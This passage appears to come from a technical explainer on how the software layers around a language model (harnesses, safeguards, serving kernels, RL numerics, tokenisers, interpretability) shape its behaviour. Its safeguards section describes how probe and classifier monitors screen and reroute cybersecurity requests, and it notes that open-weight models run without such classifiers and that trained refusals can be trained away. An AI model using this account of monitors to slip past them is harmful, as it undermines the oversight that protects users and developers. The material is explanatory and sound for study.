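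Memory between conversations usually works in a similar way. The harness saves notes, such as "the user is allergic to nuts," and inserts them into later prompts. Deleting a note keeps that information out of future prompts. Removing the information would be much harder if training had put it into the weights.

A long conversation eventually exceeds the model's context limit. The harness can then drop the oldest messages, which is called rolling truncation, or replace them with a summary written by a model, which is called compaction. A 5,000-token summary of 170,000 tokens loses most details but can keep the goal and the main findings. Truncation can drop both, and it also makes the KV cache less useful because it keeps changing the start of the sequence.

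### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

Context management can matter a great deal on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small grid games in which players must discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) investigates why GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did badly on it. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see a record of its past moves with brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. A full frame of 64 by 64 cells takes at least 4,096 characters, so at most about 42 full frames fit.

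OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced truncation with compaction, as it does in ChatGPT and Codex. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later found an even larger effect. On 3 September 2026, it published results for GPT-6 Astra on a private set of games. Its Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model selects. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the context management designed by the model's developer. For Astra, this means keeping the reasoning from one request to the next and compacting long conversations.

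| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

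The best-known pair of scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, comes from different effort settings. At the same setting, the two harnesses' scores differ by 35.9 percentage points at maximum effort and 45.1 at high effort. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every setting. When both harnesses solved the same game at the same effort, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.66 times as fast.

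ARC Prize switched on both features together, so the scores don't show how much each contributed. The bottom row has reasoning effort set to none, which should leave little private reasoning to keep, but the score still rose by 61.5 points. Much of that gain probably came from how the harness handled the rest of the conversation.

### Which score measures the model?

Neither score measures the weights alone, because a model can't play without software that shows it the grid and carries out its moves. ARC Prize recommends the Standard harness for comparing models from different companies. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the 7.8% came from that harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement.

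However, the 62.7% score underestimates the most these weights can do, since the same weights scored far higher when the harness kept more of the model's earlier work. Neither feature that ARC Prize describes gives the model any rules or solutions. The human testers could also remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so in this respect the Provider Adapter makes the model's test conditions more like theirs.

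The Standard harness also tests whether the model can work out what to write down. Astra used a compact shorthand, with entries such as "retract10 to2" for a planned change to part of a game. ARC Prize argues that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. That is a reasonable demand, but the 99.9% result is better evidence of how well Astra works in OpenAI's own products.

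A harness can also add abilities that the model lacks by itself. In another test, Astra could run code, and it wrote maze solvers and planners for individual games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no such help. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with it, compared with the model's official 30.16%. This is weaker evidence than ARC Prize's tests because the company was reporting on its own product, but it also suggests that a harness can raise a model's score.

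### Safeguards outside the weights

Training teaches a model to refuse some requests. Developers also run separate safeguards around the model, and these can turn one set of weights into two products. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the two as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable 5.1 is open to the general public, while Mythos 5.1 is available only to people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. (Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2.)

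For requests about cybersecurity, Fable 5.1 works as follows:

1. A probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations. Probes are usually simple, often just a weighted sum with a threshold, and the network has to compute the activations anyway, so this costs little.
2. If the probe flags a conversation, a second language model, trained as a classifier, examines it. The two verdicts together determine whether the software blocks the request.
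3. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answers the blocked request instead.

The second stage helps because harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and the probe catches 99% of harmful requests but also flags 1% of harmless ones. It would flag about 100 harmless requests for every harmful one. If the classifier then wrongly flagged only 1% of those, about one of the 100 would still be flagged. In practice the two stages may make some of the same mistakes, which would leave more flagged. At the launch of the earlier Fable 5, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) said that the safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

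The safeguards make a large difference in the areas they cover. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 produced a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts on a test with Firefox's JavaScript engine. Anthropic reports no such scores for Fable 5.1. Fable's classifiers fired consistently on all the cybersecurity tests, so Anthropic concludes that Fable performs almost the same as Opus 4.8 on them.

Other tests show smaller effects. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, according to Anthropic figures reported by TechSpot. The two share the same weights, so the gap must come from the safeguards or from random variation between runs. On Toolathlon, the fallback model completed all or part of 11 of Fable's 324 attempts, and the classifiers ended another four, which counted as failures. Fable's score of 77.8% therefore measures a system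 of several models.

Fallback can also have side effects. Anthropic found that it made Fable 5.1's behaviour slightly worse on several measures, because the fallback models were less well aligned with Anthropic's intentions. These models were also less capable of giving dangerous help.

Developers can update an external safeguard without retraining the main model, and can apply different rules to different customers. But the safeguard works only while the developer controls the server. Anybody who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the classifiers, although any refusals it learned in training remain until somebody trains them away. External safeguards can also fail on the developer's own servers. Anthropic considers the ones on Fable 5.1 extremely difficult, but not impossible, to get around.

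### What users can't see

People who use a chat app usually can't see its system instructions. Programmers who connect to the same model directly normally write their own instructions, so the model may answer differently in their programs than in the app. Anthropic found that its app's safety instructions improved the model's behaviour, but this finding didn't automatically apply to other companies' products built on the same model.

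Users can sometimes see when their request is routed to another model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that users see the fallback when a classifier blocks their request. Other products may choose between models without telling the user, for instance to save money on easy questions.

Companies often hide the model's reasoning or show only a summary, which can leave out steps that affected the answer. ARC Prize couldn't read the reasoning that its Provider Adapter harness preserved for Astra. Anthropic let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, use the model behind Mythos 5.1 with its reasoning visible for ten working days before the release.

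Changes over time are also hard to follow. A new version number often indicates new weights, but a company can change the system instructions, the classifiers or the harness and keep the product's name. When Fable 5 came out, flagged biology requests went to Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic later sent them to Opus 5 without renaming the product. Anthropic announced its changes to the biology safeguards, but companies don't have to announce every such change. A user who gets a worse answer than last month usually can't tell which part of the system changed, or whether the difference is due to chance. Programmers can rule out some causes by choosing a fixed model version and using their own harness, but the safeguards on the company's servers may still change.

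## How do faults in the lower layers reach the user?

An interface hides the details of the layer below, but those details can still change how the layers above behave. Programmers call this a leaky abstraction, a term the software developer Joel Spolsky popularised in 2002. One example is the matrix multiplication described earlier, which took about twice as long after the matrix grew by eight columns, for reasons that can't be seen in the line of Python. In AI systems, leaks can change the output as well as the speed. The altered text is usually still fluent, so users may not notice that anything went wrong.

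### Different replies at temperature zero

At temperature zero, the generation software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same reply. Thinking Machines tested this by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights and generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with Feynman's date of birth and the word "in". Then 992 replies continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

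Thinking Machines points out that a language model's forward pass normally contains no kernels that add up numbers in an unpredictable order, so a server that processes exactly the same set of requests twice gets exactly the same results. Some other GPU kernels do add up results in whatever order their threads finish, and rounding makes the total depend on that order. People often use this to explain why a language model gives different outputs for the same prompt.

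In practice the set of requests keeps changing, and this can affect a reply in three steps:

1. The server combines a user's request with whatever others have arrived, so the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is.
2. As with the matrix products described earlier, the batch size influences the choice of kernel and therefore the order of the additions, so rounding produces slightly different logits.
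3. If two tokens are almost tied, the difference can change which one comes out on top. Every later pass then works on a different text.

Other people's requests can therefore change a user's reply even though none of their text gets into it.

Before its training step, the small network from earlier sections produced the logits (1, 1, 0) for the input (1, 2), so the first two tokens were exactly tied. The next number above 1 in BF16 is 1.0078. If rounding raises one of the tied logits to that value, its token is chosen at temperature zero. With random sampling at a temperature of 1, the same change would only raise the token's probability from 0.422 to 0.424.

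*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a near tie of this kind in a real model. In one run, the word "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In another run, with the same question and the same text up to that point, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%.

### How much the differences affect accuracy

Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation across set-ups, in percentage points, of each model's accuracy on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME mathematics competition.

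| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

The largest figure, 9.15 points, amounts to fewer than three problems, since each problem is worth 3.3 points. On a larger mathematics test, MATH500, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was 1.04 points. More than 90% of its MATH500 replies differed somewhere between set-ups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Most of the BF16 differences must therefore have either not affected whether the answer was correct or cancelled each other out.

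Reasoning models vary more because they write much longer replies. A long reply contains more near ties, and a different word early on can lead to a different line of reasoning. The two reasoning models' replies to the same AIME problem typically varied in length by about 9,000 tokens in BF16.

These results are a good reason to distrust a single run on a small test, even at temperature zero. A new method's three-point gain may come only from a favourable batch size. Averaging over many random samples reduces this variation. With 64 samples per problem, the BF16 accuracy of the most variable model had a standard deviation of only 0.37 points across six set-ups. Yuan and colleagues tested no model larger than 8 billion weights, so the effect on today's largest models could be bigger or smaller.

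FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time. An alternative is to store the weights in BF16 and convert each matrix to FP32 just before using it. This takes 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of replies differed.

### The price of identical replies

Thinking Machines solved the problem with batch-invariant kernels, which give an input the same result whatever else is in the batch. Only matrix multiplication, normalisation and attention need new kernels, because these operations add up many numbers.

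The simplest method for matrix multiplication is to use one kernel configuration for all sizes, but this was about 20% slower than cuBLAS. Attention is harder because a long text has too many keys for one group of threads to process quickly. The usual software divides the keys into as many parts as it needs to keep the chip busy, so the number of parts depends on the load. For instance, it might divide 1,000 keys into four parts of 250. Thinking Machines fixed the size of the parts instead, so 1,000 keys always become three parts of 256 and one of 232.

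With the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test, a model with 8 billion weights took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short replies with the standard software, 55 seconds with the batch-invariant kernels, and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention kernel.

*LLM-42* (2026), which proposes a different way to get repeatable replies, argues that batch-invariant kernels suit real servers poorly. If even one request needs a repeatable reply, the whole batch has to use the slower kernels, which in one test cut tokens per second by 56%. Newer methods cause much less slowdown. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the shape of the batch fixed, so that the ordinary kernels always add in the same order. This added 5.4% to 6.9% to the running time, while the batch-invariant mode of vLLM, a widely used serving program, more than doubled it. *Detent* (Xin,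 Feng and colleagues, 2026) fixes only the few values through which the batch size influences the choice of kernel. Its system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its model of that name, describes batch-invariant kernels for training and serving and calls their overhead minimal. All of these figures come from the methods' own developers, but they suggest that the early slowdowns were mostly due to unoptimised code.

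Even with batch invariance, replies can differ from one setup to another. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found identical results only when the researchers fixed the GPU model, software versions, number format, kernels and the way the model was divided among chips. Any order of additions causes rounding errors, and a batch-invariant kernel makes the same ones every time, so identical replies aren't necessarily better.

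### Anthropic's faults in 2025

In August and September 2025, three faults made some of Claude's replies worse. Anthropic runs Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, Amazon Trainium chips and Google TPUs, and each kind needs its own low-level optimisations.

The history of one of the faults goes back to December 2024, when engineers noticed that the TPU version sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero and added a workaround. They later traced the problem to a mismatch in precision. Claude's software computed token probabilities in BF16, but the TPU compiler, XLA, converted some operations to FP32 to make them faster. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.4225 and 0.4220. In FP32 the first is larger, but in BF16 both round to 0.4219, so a step that uses BF16 may pick the second token as the most probable. In Claude's case, such disagreements sometimes removed the most probable token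 from consideration.

In late August 2025, Anthropic rewrote the code that selects tokens and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. This exposed a different bug that the workaround had been hiding by accident. The software used approximate top-k to find the most probable tokens quickly. This method should make mistakes only among the least likely tokens, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations, the compiled version returned completely wrong results.

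Dropping the most likely token can make a wrong answer much more likely. If "Canberra" has a probability of 0.9 after "The capital of Australia is", and "Sydney" has 0.05, removing "Canberra" raises the probability of "Sydney" to 0.5. Engineers had trouble finding the cause because the bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic switched to an exact top-k, which turned out to be only slightly slower, and moved some other operations to FP32. It confirmed the bug only for Claude Haiku 3.5, but suspects that it also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

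In another fault, some misconfigured TPU servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. As a result, a few users who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, and others got obvious syntax errors in code.

The fault with the best published figures was in how requests were assigned to servers, not in arithmetic. From 5 August, the software sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for texts of up to a million tokens. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how the software spread requests over servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. The software tended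 to send follow-up messages to the same server, so some people were affected for longer.

### Why the evaluations missed them

Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety tests and tried changes on a small group first, but none of these caught the faults. One reason was that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a bad token in the middle of a solution may not change the final answer.

Rare faults are also hard to see in benchmark scores, which vary by chance. Misrouting 0.8% of requests would have lowered a score by less than a point, even if every misrouted request had produced a wrong answer. On a 500-question test with 70% accuracy, chance alone typically moves the score by about two points. A test that doesn't go through the same routing software as users' requests couldn't detect the misrouting at all.

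User reports were confusing because the three faults overlapped and had different symptoms on different platforms. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with what looked like a standard routing change. Its privacy rules also made examples of the problem harder to find, because they limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback.

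### Two versions of the same model in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, developers usually generate the model's replies with a fast inference engine, such as vLLM, and compute the gradients with a separate training engine. Both load the same weights, but their kernels round differently, so they give slightly different probabilities to the same token. The policy gradient then combines samples from one set of probabilities with gradients from another, so training is no longer fully on-policy. Qi and colleagues point out that this biases the gradient. Training also improves the model as it runs on the training engine, but users get replies from the inference engine.

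The two engines' probabilities usually differ very little but occasionally differ a lot. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example in which the inference engine generated "The problem states that", but the training engine, given the first three words, assigned a higher probability to a colon and a line break than to "that". Mixture-of-experts models are especially vulnerable. According to Yu, Zhao and colleagues in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small numerical difference can make the two engines select different experts, and the difference then spreads through all the later blocks.

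Reinforcement learning can collapse for many reasons, including bad settings and badly designed rewards. To isolate the mismatch, the *Diagnosing* paper built VeXact, an inference engine whose probabilities match the training engine's exactly. It then compared two training runs of a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights, one using vLLM and the other using VeXact. With vLLM, the average training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, and the reward on competition problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, these rewards rose to 0.753 and 0.534. The mismatch was the only difference between the runs, so this is strong evidence that it can cause a collapse by itself. Runs with a different algorithm, smaller models and several random seeds gave broadly similar results.

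### Importance weighting

The oldest remedy leaves the mismatch in place and corrects for it. Training software multiplies the gradient for each token by the ratio of its two probabilities:

k = p / q,

where p comes from the training engine and q from the inference engine. If p is 0.30 and q is 0.25, the token counts 1.2 times. This makes up for the fact that the inference engine produces the token less often than the training engine would.

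A correction for a whole reply multiplies the ratios of all its tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens had a ratio of 1.01, the reply would get a weight of about 21,000 and dominate the batch. Developers therefore cap large weights or discard the samples that have them, which brings back some of the bias.

Yu and colleagues show that a fixed cap treats tokens unevenly. They rewrite the ratio as

k = p + (1 - p) × exp(ε),

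where ε is the difference between the two engines' log-odds, log(p / (1 - p)) and log(q / (1 - q)). Suppose exp(ε) is 3. For a token with p = 0.99, k is 1.02, and for one with p = 0.1, k is 2.8. A cap of 2 affects only the uncertain token, although the engines disagree equally about both. Yu and colleagues found that the typical size of ε hardly depends on how confident the model is, so they cap k at 1 + λ(1 - p), where λ is a constant. On three mixture-of-experts models, this gave a higher average score over five mathematics tests than the other corrections they tried.

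Whether a correction prevents a collapse seems to depend on the set-up. In Thinking Machines' experiment, training collapsed without importance weighting and ran smoothly with it. In Qi and colleagues' BF16 runs, weighting each token separately only delayed the collapse, while discarding whole replies with large ratios prevented it. *Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result, that only capped weights for single tokens prevented collapse. In the VeXact experiments, combining capped token weights with rejection of whole replies came close to the result with no mismatch. The researchers could tell only because they had exact runs for comparison. Most developers don't, so they have to choose the thresholds by trial and error.

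### Identical numerics and FP16

Developers can also remove the mismatch by using the same batch-invariant kernels in both engines. In 2025, Qi and colleagues doubted that this was practical, since it takes a lot of expert work and might not carry over to other models. Xin and colleagues later weakened this objection with a system whose training engine reproduced every probability from the inference engine bit for bit, while generation took only 3% longer than usual. Training in BF16 stayed stable, while the standard run collapsed.

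Qi and colleagues propose a simpler fix, which is to use FP16 instead of BF16 in both engines. FP16's rounding is eight times finer, and in their measurements this made the mismatch over whole replies about 24 times smaller. To test the effect on learning, they selected 1,460 mathematics problems that a small model solved in 20% to 80% of its attempts. A reliable training method should bring the model close to 100% on these problems, because it already solves each one sometimes.

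| Method | Highest training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO in BF16 | 73% and 84% in two software frameworks | Collapsed |
| GRPO in BF16, capped token weights | 82% and 88% | Collapsed |
| GRPO in BF16, discarding replies with large ratios | 95% | Stable but slow |
| Policy gradient in FP16, importance weighting | 99% | Stable |

Training in BF16 with FP32 inference was also stable, but inference took nearly three times as long. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that FP16's narrow range could cause problems in extremely large models.

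*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports the proposal, since FP16 also reduced the mismatch and made training steadier in its experiments. Zhang and colleagues disagree. Changing the number format did not prevent collapse in their test, and they argue that the mismatch is partly a symptom of unstable training. In their runs, the mismatch grew along with the noise in the gradient, and reducing the learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.0000001 kept the mismatch small. They suggest starting to lower the learning rate after the replies suddenly get longer, which happened well before the collapse in their experiments.

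The VeXact result and this objection are compatible. Rounding differences can start the trouble, large updates can then move the weights to a region where those differences grow, and stopping either may be enough. But Zhang and colleagues' test counts against Qi and colleagues' stronger claim that FP16 alone virtually eliminates the problem.

### Updates that never reach the model in use

*bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (Gao and Gao, 2026) describes a related fault that the usual checks can't detect. The inference engine uses a BF16 copy of the main FP32 weights. Near 0.02, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. If Adam moves a weight by 0.000001 per step, the rounded copy changes only after about 60 steps in the same direction.

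In a model with 1.7 billion weights, only 0.4% to 0.5% of the copied weights changed in each step, and the copy lagged 50 to 150 steps behind the main weights. Developers normally look for a mismatch by comparing the probabilities from the training and inference engines. Here both engines used weights rounded the same way, so their probabilities agreed almost perfectly even as the main weights moved away from those in both engines.

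Gao and Gao solve this by making the copy with stochastic rounding and computing the loss with that same copy. Training failed when they used stochastic rounding alone. With both changes, accuracy was higher by an average of 6.1 points over 25 pairs of runs, and by more than a point in 18 of them. The models had at most 4 billion weights, and larger ones may respond differently. FP16 would shorten the delay in the example from about 60 steps to about 8, which might explain part of its advantage in other experiments.

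### Letters and glitch tokens

Tokenisation can cause errors even when all the arithmetic is correct. The small tokeniser described earlier splits "branch" into b-ran-c-h, and the network receives four token numbers. The number for "ran" doesn't show that the token contains the letter "a". The network can learn this only from its training text, for example from lists of spelled-out words or discussions of typing errors. It has more chances to learn the spelling of common tokens than of rare ones. Counting letters is harder still, because the network must combine the spellings of several tokens.

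This is why models have famously miscounted the r's in "strawberry". A reasoning model can avoid the mistake by first writing the word one letter at a time, which gives each letter its own token, and a model with tools can run a line of code. The cause remains in any 2026 model that reads merged tokens, but the error is easier to avoid and is most likely when a model answers immediately or deals with a rare word. Invented words are now a better test than "strawberry", because that question and its answer have been widely published online.

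Glitch tokens have a different cause. In 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found that GPT-3 models couldn't repeat certain strings. When asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", one model answered "distribute". The string was the name of a Reddit user who posted very often in a forum where people count upwards together. It was apparently common enough in the tokeniser's sample of text to become a token, but almost absent from the text used to train the network.

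A token's row in the embedding table gets a gradient from the input side only when the token occurs in the training text. If it never occurs, the network doesn't learn what the token means. The gradient through the output softmax still lowers the token's logit at every position, because the token is never the correct answer, so the network learns not to produce it. A user who asks the network to repeat the token's string is therefore giving it an almost meaningless vector and requesting an output that training has made unlikely.

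Developers can prevent this by choosing the tokens from the same text that trains the network, or by removing tokens that hardly occur in it. The problem returned in 2024, when OpenAI introduced a larger vocabulary with GPT-4o and users found that many of its longest Chinese tokens were phrases from spam and pornography sites. That year, Sander Land and Max Bartolo showed how to find suspicious tokens from a model's weights and confirmed under-trained tokens in many open-weight models. Anyone can run this check on an open-weight model from 2026. Outsiders can only test a closed model by asking it to repeat unusual strings, so they can't easily tell how many glitch tokens remain.

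### How engineers catch such faults

Many of these faults arose from interactions between parts that each worked as designed. The kernels for small and large batches are both correct within normal rounding, and the XLA compiler switched to FP32 as intended. A tokeniser can compress its own sample of text well and still contain tokens that the network never learns. Testing each part separately would have missed these faults, and none of them made the program crash.

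Tests of numerical code usually accept small differences, because different kernels round differently. Thinking Machines criticises the habit of loosening this tolerance when a test fails, because it can hide real bugs. Deterministic, batch-invariant kernels allow a much stricter test, in which any difference is a fault. *DeepSeek-V4* gives easier debugging as one reason for using them. Comparing results from different hardware also helps to find bugs. Anthropic's engineers reduced the top-k bug to a short program that gave wrong results on TPUs and correct ones on ordinary processors.

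A check can also miss a fault by comparing the wrong things. Gao and Gao found the delayed updates by comparing the rounded copy with the main weights, a comparison that none of the frameworks they examined made. In one set-up of the VeXact experiments, a standard measure of how far training had moved the model stayed nearly flat for 700 steps, although the reward was already falling.

After faults in its own systems, Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and decided to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users. It also added a test for unexpected characters in replies. Engineers can write such a test only for a symptom they already know about, so Anthropic still asks users to report strange replies.

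## Why is the behaviour hard to explain when every operation is known?

Anthropic's engineers could prove that the top-k code was faulty, because it returned something other than the most probable tokens. When a model gives a wrong answer without such a fault, every multiplication is correct and the weights are the ones that training produced, so there is no incorrect step to find. An explanation has to show how billions of correct operations led to that answer instead of another. Researchers call this difficulty opacity, and it has causes in several layers.

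### Size, search, feedback and secrecy

GPT-3's behaviour is hard to explain mainly because nobody documented what its 175 billion weights do. The number of weights adds to the difficulty, since reading them at one per second would take about 5,500 years. But NVIDIA's H100 chip has 80 billion transistors, and its designers can still explain it because they built it from repeated modules with documented functions.

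The behaviour is hard to explain because the model's weights are learned. Gradient descent found them by reducing a loss that measures only the output. Keller and Eisenmann point out that we know the hardware, the sequence of matrix operations and the training objective, but still can't predict a model's abilities from them.

Testing the finished model doesn't settle how it works, because the same wrong answers can fit different explanations. Keller and Eisenmann describe a dispute over GPT-3.5, which passed tests about a person who is misled by a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". When the bag was transparent, the model often still answered as if the person had been misled. The psychologist Tomer Ullman took such failures as evidence that it didn't track beliefs at all. Other researchers later found that many of these errors disappeared when the prompt spelled out what a transparent bag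 lets a person see.

The generation layer adds another difficulty because each chosen token becomes part of the next input. Explaining one forward pass explains only one token, and a long solution may take 10,000 passes. If a reply has 20 places where two tokens are about equally likely, the model can produce about a million different versions of it. The harness also inserts files and search results into the input, so the reason for an answer may be text from a web page.

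Secrecy is a different problem because someone has the missing information. Companies can withhold a model's weights and training data, as well as its system instructions and reasoning. Most of the methods described below need the model's activations, so outsiders can't use them on a closed model. But publishing everything wouldn't make a model transparent. The developers of Olmo 3 released its data, code and weights, and the weights are still billions of unlabelled numbers.

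### Why a single weight need not have a meaning

Swapping or rescaling the small network's hidden values, as described earlier, changes its weights but not its outputs. Without ReLU, when only the matrices W and U act on the input, many other changes also leave the outputs alone. For any invertible matrix R,

UW = (UR)(R⁻¹W),

because R and R⁻¹ cancel out. If R has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the rows of the two matrices change as follows:

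| | Original | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| First matrix | (0.5, 0.25), (-1, 1) | (1.5, -0.75), (-1, 1) |
| Second matrix | (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0) | (1, 1), (0, 1), (0, 0) |

The logits stay the same for every input, but the weight that was 0.25 is now -0.75. The first hidden value used to rise as the second input grew, and now it falls. The weight's value therefore has no meaning apart from the rest of the network.

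ReLU limits this freedom. For the input (1, 2), the changed network has the hidden values (0, 1), and its logits are still (1, 1, 0). For (2, 1), the hidden values are (2.25, -1). ReLU replaces the -1 with 0, so the second matrix can no longer undo the change, and the first logit is 2.25 instead of 1.25. With ReLU, only swapping hidden values and rescaling them by positive numbers can keep the logits the same for every input. This distinguishes individual hidden values from mixtures of them, and researchers sometimes do find one that responds to a recognisable concept.

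Other parts of a transformer leave more freedom to change the weights without changing the output. In an attention head, one matrix produces the values, the software averages them, and a second matrix mixes the result. Averaging is linear, so in each of GPT-3's heads, multiplying the first matrix by any invertible 128-by-128 matrix R and the second by R's inverse would leave the output unchanged.

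A programmer could also change every number in the running vector (the residual stream) without changing any of the model's outputs. In a model with the common normalisation described earlier, they would first move the normalisation's learned weights into the next matrix, then rotate the running vector throughout the network and adjust every matrix that reads from it or adds to it. This works because normalisation divides the vector by a measure of its size, which rotating the vector doesn't change but stretching it in one direction would.

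Researchers look for meaning in directions instead of in the running vector's individual numbers. A direction is also a list of numbers, and its dot product with the running vector gives a reading that stays the same when both are rotated together.

### More features than dimensions

Models seem to represent many more features (properties of the input, such as "this text is French") than they have neurons (the individual hidden values). This is called superposition, and it makes a network's directions harder to list than if it used one for each dimension. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives superposition as a likely part of the reason a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things.

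Three features can share two activations if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

- A, French text: (1, 0)
- B, sport: (-0.5, 0.866)
- C, a legal contract: (-0.5, -0.866)

The network adds up the directions of the features that are present, each multiplied by its strength. A later step can read a feature by taking the dot product of this sum with the feature's direction and applying ReLU.

| Features present, with strength | Activations | Readings for A, B and C |
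|---|---|---|
| A (1) | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| A (1) and B (1) | (0.5, 0.866) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A (1) and B (0.5) | (0.75, 0.433) | 0.75, 0, 0 |
| A, B and C (1 each) | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, its reading is exact. When two are present, the readings are too low and the weaker feature can disappear, and when all three are present in equal strength, every reading is zero. The arrangement therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together. The first activation depends on all three features, so a researcher who looked at it alone would find no single meaning.

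Vectors with more dimensions reduce the interference. Two different directions in the example have a dot product of -0.5. In GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions, the dot product of two random directions of length 1 typically has a magnitude of about 0.009, so a great many features can share the space with little interference.

### Probes

A researcher who already has a feature in mind can look for it with a probe, like the one that screens requests to Claude Fable 5.1. The researcher fits the probe's weighted sum by running many inputs through the network and labelling each one according to the feature.

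*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tests what a transformer represents when it learns to predict sequences from a known process. One such process repeatedly produces a 0, then a 1, then either digit at random. An observer who has seen nothing should give 0 and 1 equal probabilities. An observer who has seen "0, 1" should do the same, because the random digit is next, but also knows that a 0 and then a 1 will follow it. The two observers make the same prediction for the next token but hold different beliefs about the state of the process.

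In the main experiment, the process had three hidden states, and theory predicted that the correct beliefs would form a fractal. A probe that estimated the three probabilities from the network's 64 final activations recovered that pattern, even when Shai and colleagues fitted the probe on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. The pattern vanished when they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, so the probe hadn't forced the activations into the expected shape.

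For another process, in which different beliefs often lead to the same next-token prediction, the probe failed on the last running vector but succeeded when the researchers joined the running vectors from all the blocks. A probe on a single block can therefore miss information present in the network.

These were small transformers with artificial data, where the researchers knew the right answer. A probe also shows only that information is present. The network might never use that information, so researchers need to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

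### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for features that nobody has named in advance. It is a small separate network that turns an activation vector x into a much longer list h, then rebuilds x from that list:

h = ReLU(Ex + b), rebuilt x = Dh

Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the biases b to reduce

(squared error of the rebuilt x) + λ × (sum of the entries of h).

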